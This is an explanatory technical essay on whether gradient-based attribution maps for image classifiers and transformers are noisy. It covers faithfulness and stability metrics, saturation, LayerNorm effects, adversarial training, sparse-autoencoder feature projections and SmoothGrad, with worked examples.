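# Are Gradient-Based Attributions Noisy, and Does Projecting Them onto Learned Features Make Them More Reliable?

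## What is a gradient-based attribution, and what would make one reliable?

A gradient-based attribution is a set of scores, calculated from the derivatives of a neural network's output, showing how much each part of an input contributed to that output. For an image classifier, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. A doctor might use the heatmap to check that a model's diagnosis is based on the lungs rather than an artefact of one hospital's scanner, and an engineer might use it to find the cause of a mistake. Both need the map to show accurately what the model used, but researchers often complain that gradient maps are noisy.

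One proposed remedy rewrites the gradient in terms of directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned from the first network's internal activity. Šula (2026) argues in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* that a raw gradient combines the influences of everything the network represents, so splitting it into separate learned concepts should separate signal from noise. Whether it does depends on how one defines and measures noise.

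### Gradients, inputs and activations

An image classifier turns the pixel values of a photograph, u, into a score for each class, and s(u) is the score for "dog". The gradient of s is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each pixel value. Each derivative is the rate at which the dog score changes as that value alone increases slightly. A single backward pass computes all of them, so gradient methods need little computation.

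A derivative measures how sensitive the score is to an input value, not how much that value contributes to the score. Multiplying each derivative by its input value gives gradient times input, a first-order estimate of how far the score would fall if that value went to zero. Suppose a model computes the score s = 2a + bc, with a = 1, b = 3 and c = 2. The score is 8, the gradient is (2, 2, 3), and gradient times input is (2, 6, 6). Setting any one input to zero lowers the score by exactly its entry. But setting b and c to zero together lowers the score by 6, while their entries add up to 12. In a linear model, the entries for several inputs always add up to the effect of setting those inputs to zero together, but in most deep networks they don't.

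The estimate can also fail for a single input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Reducing x to zero lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. But the derivative at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out, so both the gradient and gradient times input make the feature look irrelevant. This problem is called saturation, and methods that average the gradient along a path from zero to the input correct it.

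The same calculation works inside the network. A vision transformer cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one extra vector, the class token, which it uses to classify the picture. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically twelve in the base version. Each layer computes an update to each vector and adds it to the existing one. Researchers call this accumulating vector the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, x, with d entries. Language models have the same design, with pieces of text in place of patches.

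The gradient of the score with respect to an activation, g, also has d entries. Gradient times activation is the dot product g·x. If x = (2, −1, 3) and g = (0.5, 1, −0.2), the products are 1, −1 and −0.6, and the sum is −0.6, so setting this activation to zero should raise the score by about 0.6. Doing this at every patch position gives a heatmap of 196 squares. All such heatmaps require caution because an activation deep in the network no longer describes only the pixels at its own position. Every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer on.

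### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

The individual entries of an activation are poor units for explanation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They hypothesized that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions.

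It works in two steps. The encoder turns the activation x into K feature strengths,

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where W_enc is a learned matrix, b_enc is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of K learned directions,

x̂ = D f + b_dec,

where the columns of D are the directions d_1 to d_K. Whatever the decoder fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder's offset from x before encoding, which changes only the bookkeeping. K is normally larger than d. Their autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons, and they trained them on 8 billion activations.

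With more directions than dimensions, many different combinations of features can rebuild the same activation. The training loss settles the choice:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁.

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant α, penalises using many features or strong ones. In an example with d = 2 and offsets of zero, the three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), which gives a penalty of 7α. It also equals 5 times (0.6, 0.8), which gives a penalty of 5α, so using the single feature gives a lower loss.

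As a side effect, the penalty leaves some reconstruction error even when the training objective is fully minimized. With α = 0.4, the total loss is lowest at a strength of 4.8 instead of 5, which leaves an error of (0.12, 0.16).

Projecting a gradient onto the features means taking its dot product with each feature's direction, which gives one derivative per feature. Šula gives the example of an image patch that contains a dog's eye and some grass. The raw gradient at that patch blends the two, while an SAE might have one feature for eye-like patterns and another for grass texture, each with its own derivative.

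### Three complaints with one name

People who call an attribution noisy may mean that it looks scattered, with isolated high scores spread across the image. They may mean that it is unstable, so that an invisible change to the image changes the attribution a lot but not the prediction. Or they may mean that it is unfaithful, so that removing the parts with high scores does not affect the prediction in the way the scores imply.

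Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure scatter, instability and unfaithfulness separately. They measure scatter by entropy. They divide the absolute value of each score by the sum of the absolute values, treat the results as probabilities p_i, and compute −Σ p_i ln p_i. A map with all its weight on one feature has an entropy of 0, and a map spread evenly over four features has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39. They measure instability by the distance between the attributions of neighbouring inputs that have the same prediction, and unfaithfulness by a correlation between scores and the effects of removing features.

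A map can easily have some of these properties without the others. If a linear model gives a thousand inputs equal small weights and the inputs have similar values, its gradient-times-input map is as scattered as a map can be, yet the map predicts the effect of every removal exactly. The scatter comes from the model itself. A method that draws the same bright disc in the middle of every image produces a tidy, perfectly stable map that has nothing to do with the model.

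A third case is the score s = max(a, b). At a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, the gradient is (1, 0). Swapping the two values changes the gradient to (0, 1) but leaves the score at 1.00. Both gradients correctly describe the effect of a very small change, but they don't reliably predict the effect of removing an input. In the first case, setting a to zero lowers the score by 0.01, while gradient times input predicts a drop of 1.

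Instability is therefore not always a defect. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation ought to change wherever the model's behaviour changes, even if the predicted class does not. A model can assign two nearly identical inputs to the same class through quite different internal activity.

"Unstable" can also describe a method that relies on random sampling and can give different scores when run twice on the same input. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) study such methods in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. A plain gradient involves no random sampling, but a gradient averaged over randomly perturbed copies of the input does.

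Measures of faithfulness can also disagree with each other, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows with a model of four on-off features. The model's score is 20 with all four on, and switching them off one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The paper compares three attributions on three measures. Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in the model's score when that feature is switched off. Sufficiency is the drop when only the two features with the highest attributions are left on. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are switched off.

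| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one of the three measures. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature comes last on the other two, because the features interact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, since scores can't be tested until someone specifies what they should predict. Anyone who claims that a method "improves faithfulness" therefore needs to name the measure.

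### Measuring faithfulness by removing things

Šula's evaluation uses three faithfulness measures, and all of them remove parts of the image and watch the score.

**Faithfulness Correlation**, from Bhatt and colleagues, uses many random subsets of the same size, say 20 patches. For each subset, we add up the attribution scores, replace the patches with a baseline such as black or the average colour, and record how far the model's output falls. The metric is the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the falls, and higher is better.

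The measure is only an estimate, because nobody can test every subset, and it depends on the baseline and the subset size. In the toy model s = 2a + bc, gradient times input gave scores of (2, 6, 6). With subsets of one input, the correlation between these scores and the actual drops is +1. With subsets of two, the same scores sum to 8, 8 and 12, but the actual drops are 8, 8 and 6, so the correlation is −1.

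**Pixel Flipping** tests an attribution's ranking of pixels or patches. It removes them cumulatively, from highest attribution score to lowest, and records the score of the originally predicted class after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these class scores. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) explains that a smaller area means the attribution was better at finding the relevant pixels.

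Because removals are cumulative, the test can't isolate the effect of the lowest-ranked tenth of the image, which is removed only after everything else. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared two attribution methods and a set of random scores on one ImageNet picture. With all three, the model's confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 once the top 30% of pixels were removed, and it hardly changed after that. All three did well on a closely related cumulative measure. Across datasets, cumulative measures sometimes ranked random scores above established methods. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also reports that existing removal tests often have difficulty distinguishing valid attributions from random ones.

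Wu and colleagues proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (**SaCo**). It sorts the pixels by score and divides them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the rest intact, and records how much the predicted class's probability falls. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score caused at least as large a fall as the other, SaCo adds the difference between their total scores; otherwise it subtracts that difference. Dividing the result by the sum of all the differences gives a coefficient between −1 and 1.

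Suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. The pairs contribute +3, +5 and −2, so SaCo is 6/10, or 0.6. Random scores get an average SaCo of zero, which gives it a meaningful baseline that the cumulative measures lack.

SaCo has weaknesses too. If two groups of patches carry the same evidence, removing either one alone changes little, so SaCo treats both as unimportant. The choice of K can also reverse a comparison. In Wu and colleagues' ImageNet results, the method Transformer Attribution beats another method, ATTCAT, by 0.57 to 0.32 when K is 5 but loses by 0.29 to 0.36 when K is 20. SaCo's rankings of individual images correlate at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of older measures, which correlate with one another at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that SaCo captures something the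 others miss, but the low correlation alone is not enough to tell whether SaCo or the older measures are right.

### Why removal can mislead

All three measures involve running the network on pictures with pieces missing, which are rare in its training data. A fall in the score may mean that the missing patch mattered, but it may also mean that the network behaves erratically on unfamiliar images. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) calls deletion "itself suspect" for this reason.

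Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, measured the damage using an image classifier whose every weight they had set by hand. The classifier counted pixels of certain colours and picked the most common one, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered. One version ignored unfamiliar colours, while the other gave unpredictable output whenever one appeared, much as a trained network might. They ranked attribution methods by how well they identified the pixels that mattered, ranked them again by standard removal tests, and compared the rankings.

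| Removal test | Rank correlation with the truth, unfamiliar colours ignored | Same, unfamiliar colours disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (restore the top-scored pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (remove the top-scored pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (correlate summed scores with output changes) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Deletion is essentially Pixel Flipping, and Sensitivity-N is closely related to Faithfulness Correlation. The disruption made Deletion and Sensitivity-N less accurate and Insertion useless. Even without the disruption, no test recovered the true ranking. Zhang and colleagues used a hand-built convolutional network and chose how erratic to make it, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a trained transformer.

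The bias may not affect all methods equally. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, added random masks to a Pixel Flipping comparison and found that isolated missing pixels lower the score, apart from any loss of the information they held. A scattered attribution produces this kind of mask, so it can get a better Pixel Flipping result than a smooth one just by removing isolated pixels.

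One way around this problem is to retrain the network on images with the pieces already missing, but this takes a great deal of compute and tests a different network from the one in question. Another is to fill the gaps with plausible content from a generative model, but then the result depends on the quality of that model. Comparing each attribution with random scores under the same removal procedure takes less compute. It does not make the images more natural, but it shows whether a measure can distinguish an attribution from random scores.

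### Measuring stability

Agarwal and colleagues define three measures that don't require removal. One compares the change in an attribution with the change in the input, another with the change in the network's internal activations (relative representation stability), and the third with the change in the output. For all three, they add a little noise to the input u to make near-copies u′ (50 per input) and keep only the copies for which the model predicts the same class. They compute the attribution φ for the original and each copy, then calculate the percentage change in every score and combine these changes into one length.

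Relative input stability (RIS) divides that length by the percentage change in the input:

RIS = max over u′ of ‖(φ(u) − φ(u′)) / φ(u)‖ ÷ max(‖(u − u′) / u‖, ε).

Relative output stability (ROS) has the same numerator, but divides by the change in the model's raw class scores, h:

ROS = max over u′ of ‖(φ(u) − φ(u′)) / φ(u)‖ ÷ max(‖h(u) − h(u′)‖, ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable attribution. ROS better fits the argument that explanations may change when the model's behaviour does, because a larger change in the map can give the same ROS if the copy also shifts the outputs more. RIS and ROS values can't be compared with each other because their denominators differ.

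The formulas' weak point is the percentage change, which divides each score's change by the score itself, so tiny scores can dominate the result. If a map goes from (5, 1) to (4, 1), the numerator is 0.2. If it goes from (5, 0.001) to (5, 0.002), the numerator is 1, even though the change is too small to see. A score of exactly zero makes the numerator undefined, because ε only keeps the denominator from being zero. Attributions built from sparse features are likely to have many scores at or near zero.

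Stability scores can also change while faithfulness scores stay the same, which matters when comparing methods. Adding 10 to every score in that second map doesn't change Pixel Flipping, because the order stays the same. It doesn't change Faithfulness Correlation or SaCo either, because they compare subsets or groups of equal size, so every total shifts by the same amount. But the numerator of RIS and ROS falls from 1 to about 0.0001, so a method can look about ten thousand times more stable merely because all its scores have moved away from zero.

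## Are raw gradients noisy, and where does the noise come from?

A gradient is the exact derivative of a fixed function, so it contains no random error. If a gradient map looks like static, the cause must be either the function the network learned or a mismatch between what a derivative measures and what people want to know.

Raw gradients perform badly. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) compared gradient times input with random scores on seven vision transformers. In a deletion test where higher is better, random scores averaged 25.4 and gradient times input 30.7. In a test of how well the attribution map picks out the labelled object, random scores averaged 38.3 and gradient times input 39.9.

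Researchers disagree about why raw gradients are noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the best-known remedy, attributes the noise to gradients that fluctuate rapidly from one input to the next, but calls this a conjecture that needs more evidence. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) lists three existing explanations: the scattered pixels really do matter to the network, the gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches on or off, or the score has saturated. It adds a fourth, that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects something real in the model or a limitation of the method.

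### Gradients that shatter with depth

A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. For a given input, each unit is either active or inactive. To get the gradient, we take every path from input to output that runs only through active units, multiply the weights along it, and add up the products. Two inputs have similar gradients if they activate mostly the same paths.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how quickly this similarity disappears with depth when the weights are random. They assumed that each input activates half the units in every layer and that any two inputs both activate the same quarter of the units, so half the units active for one input are also active for the other. A path is active for both inputs only if all its units are, so the correlation between the two gradients after L layers is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 with ten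 layers.

They also built small networks with one input number, one output number and 200 units per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay to (3/4)^L. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values to a standard range, and a factor β that shrinks each layer's update makes the decay much slower still. The correlation is then roughly proportional to 1/(β√L). At 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, followed the same pattern. By 50 layers, the plain network's gradients had lost the structure they had at two layers, while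 the network with skip connections had kept it.

These results apply to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. Later papers sometimes omit this qualification. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) calls the irregularity of gradients "baked in by training" and cites shattering as one reason, but the 2017 result can't establish this. The results are also harder to apply to transformers, because transformers have skip connections throughout and the theory doesn't cover attention.

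Trained networks nevertheless have very unstable gradients. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) added random noise to 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared each network's gradients before and after. The average rank correlation between the two was about 36 times higher in networks trained to resist small pixel changes than in ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average was below about 0.03. Shattering may contribute to this, but nobody has shown how much of it remains after training.

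### Saturation hides the strong features

Saturation can make a minor feature look more important than a strong one. Suppose we add a second, minor feature z to Sarpong and Commey's curve:

s = 1 − e^(−5x) + 0.05z, with x = 1 and z = 1.

Setting x to zero lowers the score by 0.99, while setting z to zero lowers it by 0.05. But the derivative is 0.034 for x and 0.05 for z, so the minor feature, z, looks brighter on a heatmap. Heatmaps are usually scaled to their brightest value, so when the derivatives of the strong features shrink, the whole background looks brighter.

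Gradients may often be computed at saturated points, where the output barely changes with the input. Myana and colleagues faded 100 ImageNet photographs in from black over 200 steps and tracked the average output, which was flat at first, then changed rapidly, then levelled off. They describe the gradient as noisier on the two flat stretches. A plain gradient is computed only at the finished photograph, which is at the end of the second flat stretch.

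Under saturation, the derivative is correct, but it doesn't measure how the output would change if an input were removed. Saturation can't explain, however, why a patch of empty sky has a nonzero gradient.

### Irrelevant features that pass through

Kim and colleagues hypothesize that background pixels, such as those in a patch of sky, can have nonzero gradients if the background activates ReLU units in every layer. A ReLU unit lets the gradient through when its input is positive and blocks it when its input is negative, whether or not the unit matters to the decision.

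To test this, they replaced the top-left 10-by-10-pixel corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values and trained a convolutional network on the result. Test accuracy hardly changed. The corner contained no information about the class, but the gradient there was still nonzero across the test images.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in each of 100 correctly classified images and switched off activations inside the network in random order. Switching off activations at object positions reduced how far the correct class scored above the next-highest class more than switching them off at background positions did. Yet judging by eye, the network seemed to keep background features about as often as object features. They left measuring this to future work.

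They also traced the gradient backwards through a larger network, Inception V4. The background gradients were relatively small near the output and grew toward the input. They attribute this growth to repeated multiplication, which compounds small irrelevant gradients at every layer.

The corner experiment doesn't quite support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that gradient maps can be "untruthful". The corner is irrelevant to the label, but the gradient describes the trained network. If the gradient there is nonzero, changing those pixels slightly does change the score, so the gradient correctly measures a useless sensitivity that the network has learned. The map is misleading only if someone reads it as showing the evidence behind the decision.

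### Products and quotients in transformers

In a ReLU network, gradient times input, summed over all inputs, exactly equals the output if we treat the constant offsets inside the network as extra inputs. Mehri and colleagues call this FullGrad-completeness. It holds because, close to any given input, such a network is a linear function plus a constant.

Transformers break this property because they multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input. For example, if two branches compute 2x and 3x, their product at x = 1 is 6 but its derivative is 12, so gradient times input is 12, twice the output. Their quotient is 2/3 for any nonzero x, so its derivative is zero and gradient times input is also zero.

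Transformers use division throughout, in a step called LayerNorm that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the vector would leave the result unchanged if not for a tiny constant in the denominator. Gradient times input therefore sums to approximately zero across a LayerNorm.

For example, LayerNorm turns (4, 2, 0) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). For the first output, 1.22, gradient times input gives scores of (0.41, −0.41, 0), but setting the first entry to zero lowers that output by 1.93. If we treat the standard deviation as a constant when differentiating, the scores become (1.63, −0.41, 0). These add up to 1.22, and the first score is much closer to 1.93.

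Attention has a similar problem because it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. *DAVE* (2026) describes the problem for vision transformers in general. The network applies an effective transformation to each input, and the gradient combines that transformation with a second term, which measures how the transformation changes with the input.

Mehri and colleagues tested the diagnosis by changing only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stayed the same. They used a method that sums gradient times activation over all layers, and removed one correction at a time on the EVA2-S model.

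| Parts of the backward pass left uncorrected | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7 |
| Activation functions | 71.6 |
| Multiplicative gates | 67.0 |
| Attention | 65.2 |
| LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| Attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 |
| All | 48.0 |

LayerNorm accounts for most of the difference. But leaving both attention and LayerNorm uncorrected does less harm than leaving only LayerNorm uncorrected, so their errors partly offset each other and we can't assign each component a fixed share of the noise. The diagnosis also doesn't fit a dataset of medical X-rays, where the full correction lowered the deletion score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6.

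As with saturation, the derivative is correct but doesn't measure what we want to know. Scaling up the input to LayerNorm doesn't change its output, and the raw gradient correctly reflects this. Mehri and colleagues' version is no longer the derivative of the model, but it divides up the output in a way that better predicts the effect of removing parts of the image.

### Directions the data never explore

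Some parts of a gradient may have nothing to do with what the network learned from its data. Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, and b is zero in every training example. The functions 3a, 3a + 10b and 3a − 10b all give the same outputs on the data, so they have the same training loss, and adding more examples where b is zero wouldn't change that. But their gradients are (3, 0), (3, 10) and (3, −10).

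In a simple network, gradient noise can be literally random because it can come from the random starting weights. Each training step adds a multiple of an input to a first-layer weight vector. If all inputs have the form (a, 0), a weight vector that starts at (0.5, −0.8) might end at (2.1, −0.8), but its second entry never changes. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that these unchanged components can produce a large gradient at right angles to the data, and that this gradient gets larger as the data occupy fewer dimensions.

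*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), which applies this analysis to text, notes that nobody can calculate exactly how many directions a real dataset leaves unused. A direction can also be barely used. If b varies by only ±0.01, a slope that is wrong by 1 changes the output by at most 0.01, so training does little to correct it.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) provides evidence against the leftover-weights explanation. It compares the gradient at every pixel before and after ordinary training on image data. After training, the gradients were at least ten times larger and uncorrelated with their initial values, so the initial weights probably had little influence on them. The underlying problem remains, because training a deep network can change an untested slope as a side effect of fitting something else, and the new slope is still not tested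 against the data.

Kim and colleagues' random corner may be an example. When they reused that experiment to compare attribution methods, they put the same patch in the corner of every image. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so training on the rest of the image still changed the weights that processed the corner. But no training example showed how the score should respond to changes in the corner.

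Researchers often choose SAE features by checking which ones are active when a language model shows some behaviour. They then intervene, for example by adding a multiple of a chosen feature's direction to the activation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general result about whether recorded activations and outputs determine the effect of such an intervention.

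Let F(x) be the model's output as a function of the activation x, with gradient g. An intervention adds an edit Δ to the activation, and its attribution is the average of Δ·g over the prompts. Let V be the span of the differences between the recorded activations. The proof has three steps.

1. Pick any vector ζ at right angles to V, and any recorded activation x₁. Define a new function, F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁).
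2. For every recorded x, the difference x − x₁ is in V, so the added term is zero. F′ and F therefore agree on all the data.
3. The gradient of F′ is g + ζ everywhere, so the attribution changes by Δ̄·ζ, where Δ̄ is the average edit. If Δ̄ has any component outside V, we can point ζ along that component and scale it to make the attribution any number we like.

For the functions of a and b above, for example, suppose two prompts produce the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs of 3 and 9.

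| Function | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (3, 0) | Effect of adding 0.5 to a | Effect of adding 0.5 to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3a + 10b | 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 3a − 10b | 3 | 9 | 1.5 | −5 |

The data determine the effect of changing a, but not even the sign of the effect of changing b. The effect of changing both is also undetermined. If b had always been 1 in the data instead of 0, the effect of setting the whole activation to zero, which gradient times activation estimates, would be undetermined too. Limiting the curvature of F doesn't help, because the added term is linear.

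Guo and colleagues found that the condition was easy to meet in practice. They analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven. The differences between the activations in each group span at most ten dimensions, out of the hundreds or thousands in the model's activation space. In the median case, nearly all of the steering edit was outside that span. A larger sample would cover more directions, so this result doesn't show that a model's activations as a whole occupy only a few dimensions.

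The theorem limits what anyone can infer from recorded activations and outputs. The network's weights determine which of the possible functions it computes, so anyone who has them can compute the exact gradient with a backward pass. In four language models, Guo and colleagues added small multiples of feature directions and compared the measured effects with the gradient's predictions. The median ratio was between 1.000 and 1.001. When they removed single features, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of the cases where there was an effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe, which relies on correlations in the data. For large edits, at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient's predictions failed for most features.

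Along a direction the training data doesn't explore, the gradient accurately describes the network but gives no information about the data. Two networks could give the same output on every training example and still have quite different gradient maps, each accurate for its own network.

### What adversarial training changes

Retraining a network with adversarial training removes much of the noise in its gradients, which couldn't happen if differentiation itself produced the noise. At each step, adversarial training looks for the small change to the image that increases the training loss most, with no pixel changing by more than ε, and then trains the network on the altered image.

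A first-order calculation shows why adversarial training makes gradients less noisy. If G is the gradient of the loss, a small change δ to the input raises the loss by about δ·G. When each pixel can change by at most ε, the worst δ moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, which raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like ordinary training plus a penalty on that sum. An SAE's sparsity penalty has the same form and also favours a few large values over many small ones. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) develops this argument into a theory of why robust models have sparse maps, and confirms experimentally that adversarial training lowers the average sum.

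The penalty also distinguishes between some functions that fit the data equally well, such as 3a and 3a + 10b. The absolute derivatives add up to 3 for the first and 13 for the second, so the penalty favours 3a, which has no slope in b.

Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like static, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients showed the outline of the object, even without smoothing. But adversarial training made the networks much less accurate, lowering ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.6% to 56.3%.

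Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, add measures of stability and faithfulness. They trained convolutional networks in three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an extra block that blurs the feature maps early in the network. For a one-layer model, s = H(w·u), they prove that the gradient changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖u′ − u‖

when the input moves from u to u′. Lower curvature or smaller weights should therefore make gradients more stable, and the blurring aims to reduce curvature.

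The table shows their results for the plain gradient. The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all pixels have equal absolute scores and close to 1 when a single pixel has almost all the weight. ROAD tests faithfulness by removing pixels.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Gini (higher is sparser) | ROS (lower is more stable) | ROAD (higher is more faithful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
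| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, blurred | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, blurred | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
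| ImageNette | Adversarial, blurred | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, but it improved faithfulness only on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the maps became much sparser (the Gini index rose from 0.54 to 0.74) but no more faithful (the ROAD score fell from 0.22 to 0.21).

The stability results are mixed. Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images and measured how similar the maps looked before and after. Adversarial training made the maps more similar, and blurring helped further. But relative output stability (ROS) got worse with adversarial training, and blurring never brought it back to the ordinary network's level. This may be partly due to the formula, because ROS exaggerates changes in scores near zero, which are common in sparse maps. ROS also divides by the change in the model's outputs, which adversarial training is designed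 to keep small.

Among 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, 58% found the cleaner maps from the blurred adversarial network the most comprehensible, and 15% chose those from the ordinary network. But the students couldn't see what the networks based their predictions on, so their preference isn't evidence that the maps are faithful.

These experiments change the model and keep the attribution method the same, so the difference in noise must come from the model. They don't show that the ordinary network's map was wrong, and adversarial attacks are evidence that it was at least partly right. The attack in Bhusal and colleagues' study repeatedly nudges every pixel according to the sign of the loss gradient, which is a combination of the gradients of the class scores. It cut the ordinary ImageNette network's accuracy from 96.3% to 1.6%. If the scattered values in the gradient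 were meaningless, following them wouldn't change the predictions so reliably. Ordinary networks are sensitive to faint patterns spread across the whole image, so a map of that sensitivity should look scattered.

Removing the scatter can therefore remove true information about the model. Bansal and colleagues smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50's gradients by averaging them over up to 800 noisy copies of each image. The more copies they used, the more the result resembled the unsmoothed gradient of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, which lacks many of the ordinary network's sensitivities. The similarity rose by a factor of up to about 1.4.

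## What reduces the noise without a learned dictionary?

Several methods reduce gradient noise without training anything. Some average the gradient over many versions of the input, and others change how the backward pass handles attention, normalization and other products. A learned dictionary is worth training only if it works better than these methods.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results:

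SmoothGrad(u) = (1/n) Σ ∇s(u + r_k).

The entries of each noise vector r_k come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The method assumes that the useful part of the gradient persists under small changes to the picture, while the rest averages out. With 50 copies, a common setting, it takes 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

For the score s = max(a, b), with a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, the plain gradient was (1, 0), and swapping the two values changed it to (0, 1). With σ = 0.1, a is still the larger value in about 53% of the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore gives about (0.53, 0.47), and swapping the values changes this only to (0.47, 0.53).

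As n grows, the average approaches the exact gradient of a different model. That model's output is the average of s over all noisy versions of u:

s_σ(u) = E[s(u + r)], so ∇s_σ(u) = E[∇s(u + r)].

The second equation holds because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. SmoothGrad therefore accurately describes a blurred version of the network, which may behave differently from the network in use.

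Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, seem to conclude the opposite, that SmoothGrad doesn't make the gradient smooth. They expand the average as a Taylor series, which consists of the original gradient, σ²/2 times its second derivatives, and higher-order terms. No single term is a smoothed gradient, but the sum is. If the derivative is sin(ku), for example, the series is

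sin(ku) × (1 − k²σ²/2 + k⁴σ⁴/8 − …) = sin(ku) × e^(−k²σ²/2).

A slow fluctuation with kσ = 0.3 keeps 96% of its size, while a fast one with kσ = 3 keeps only 1%.

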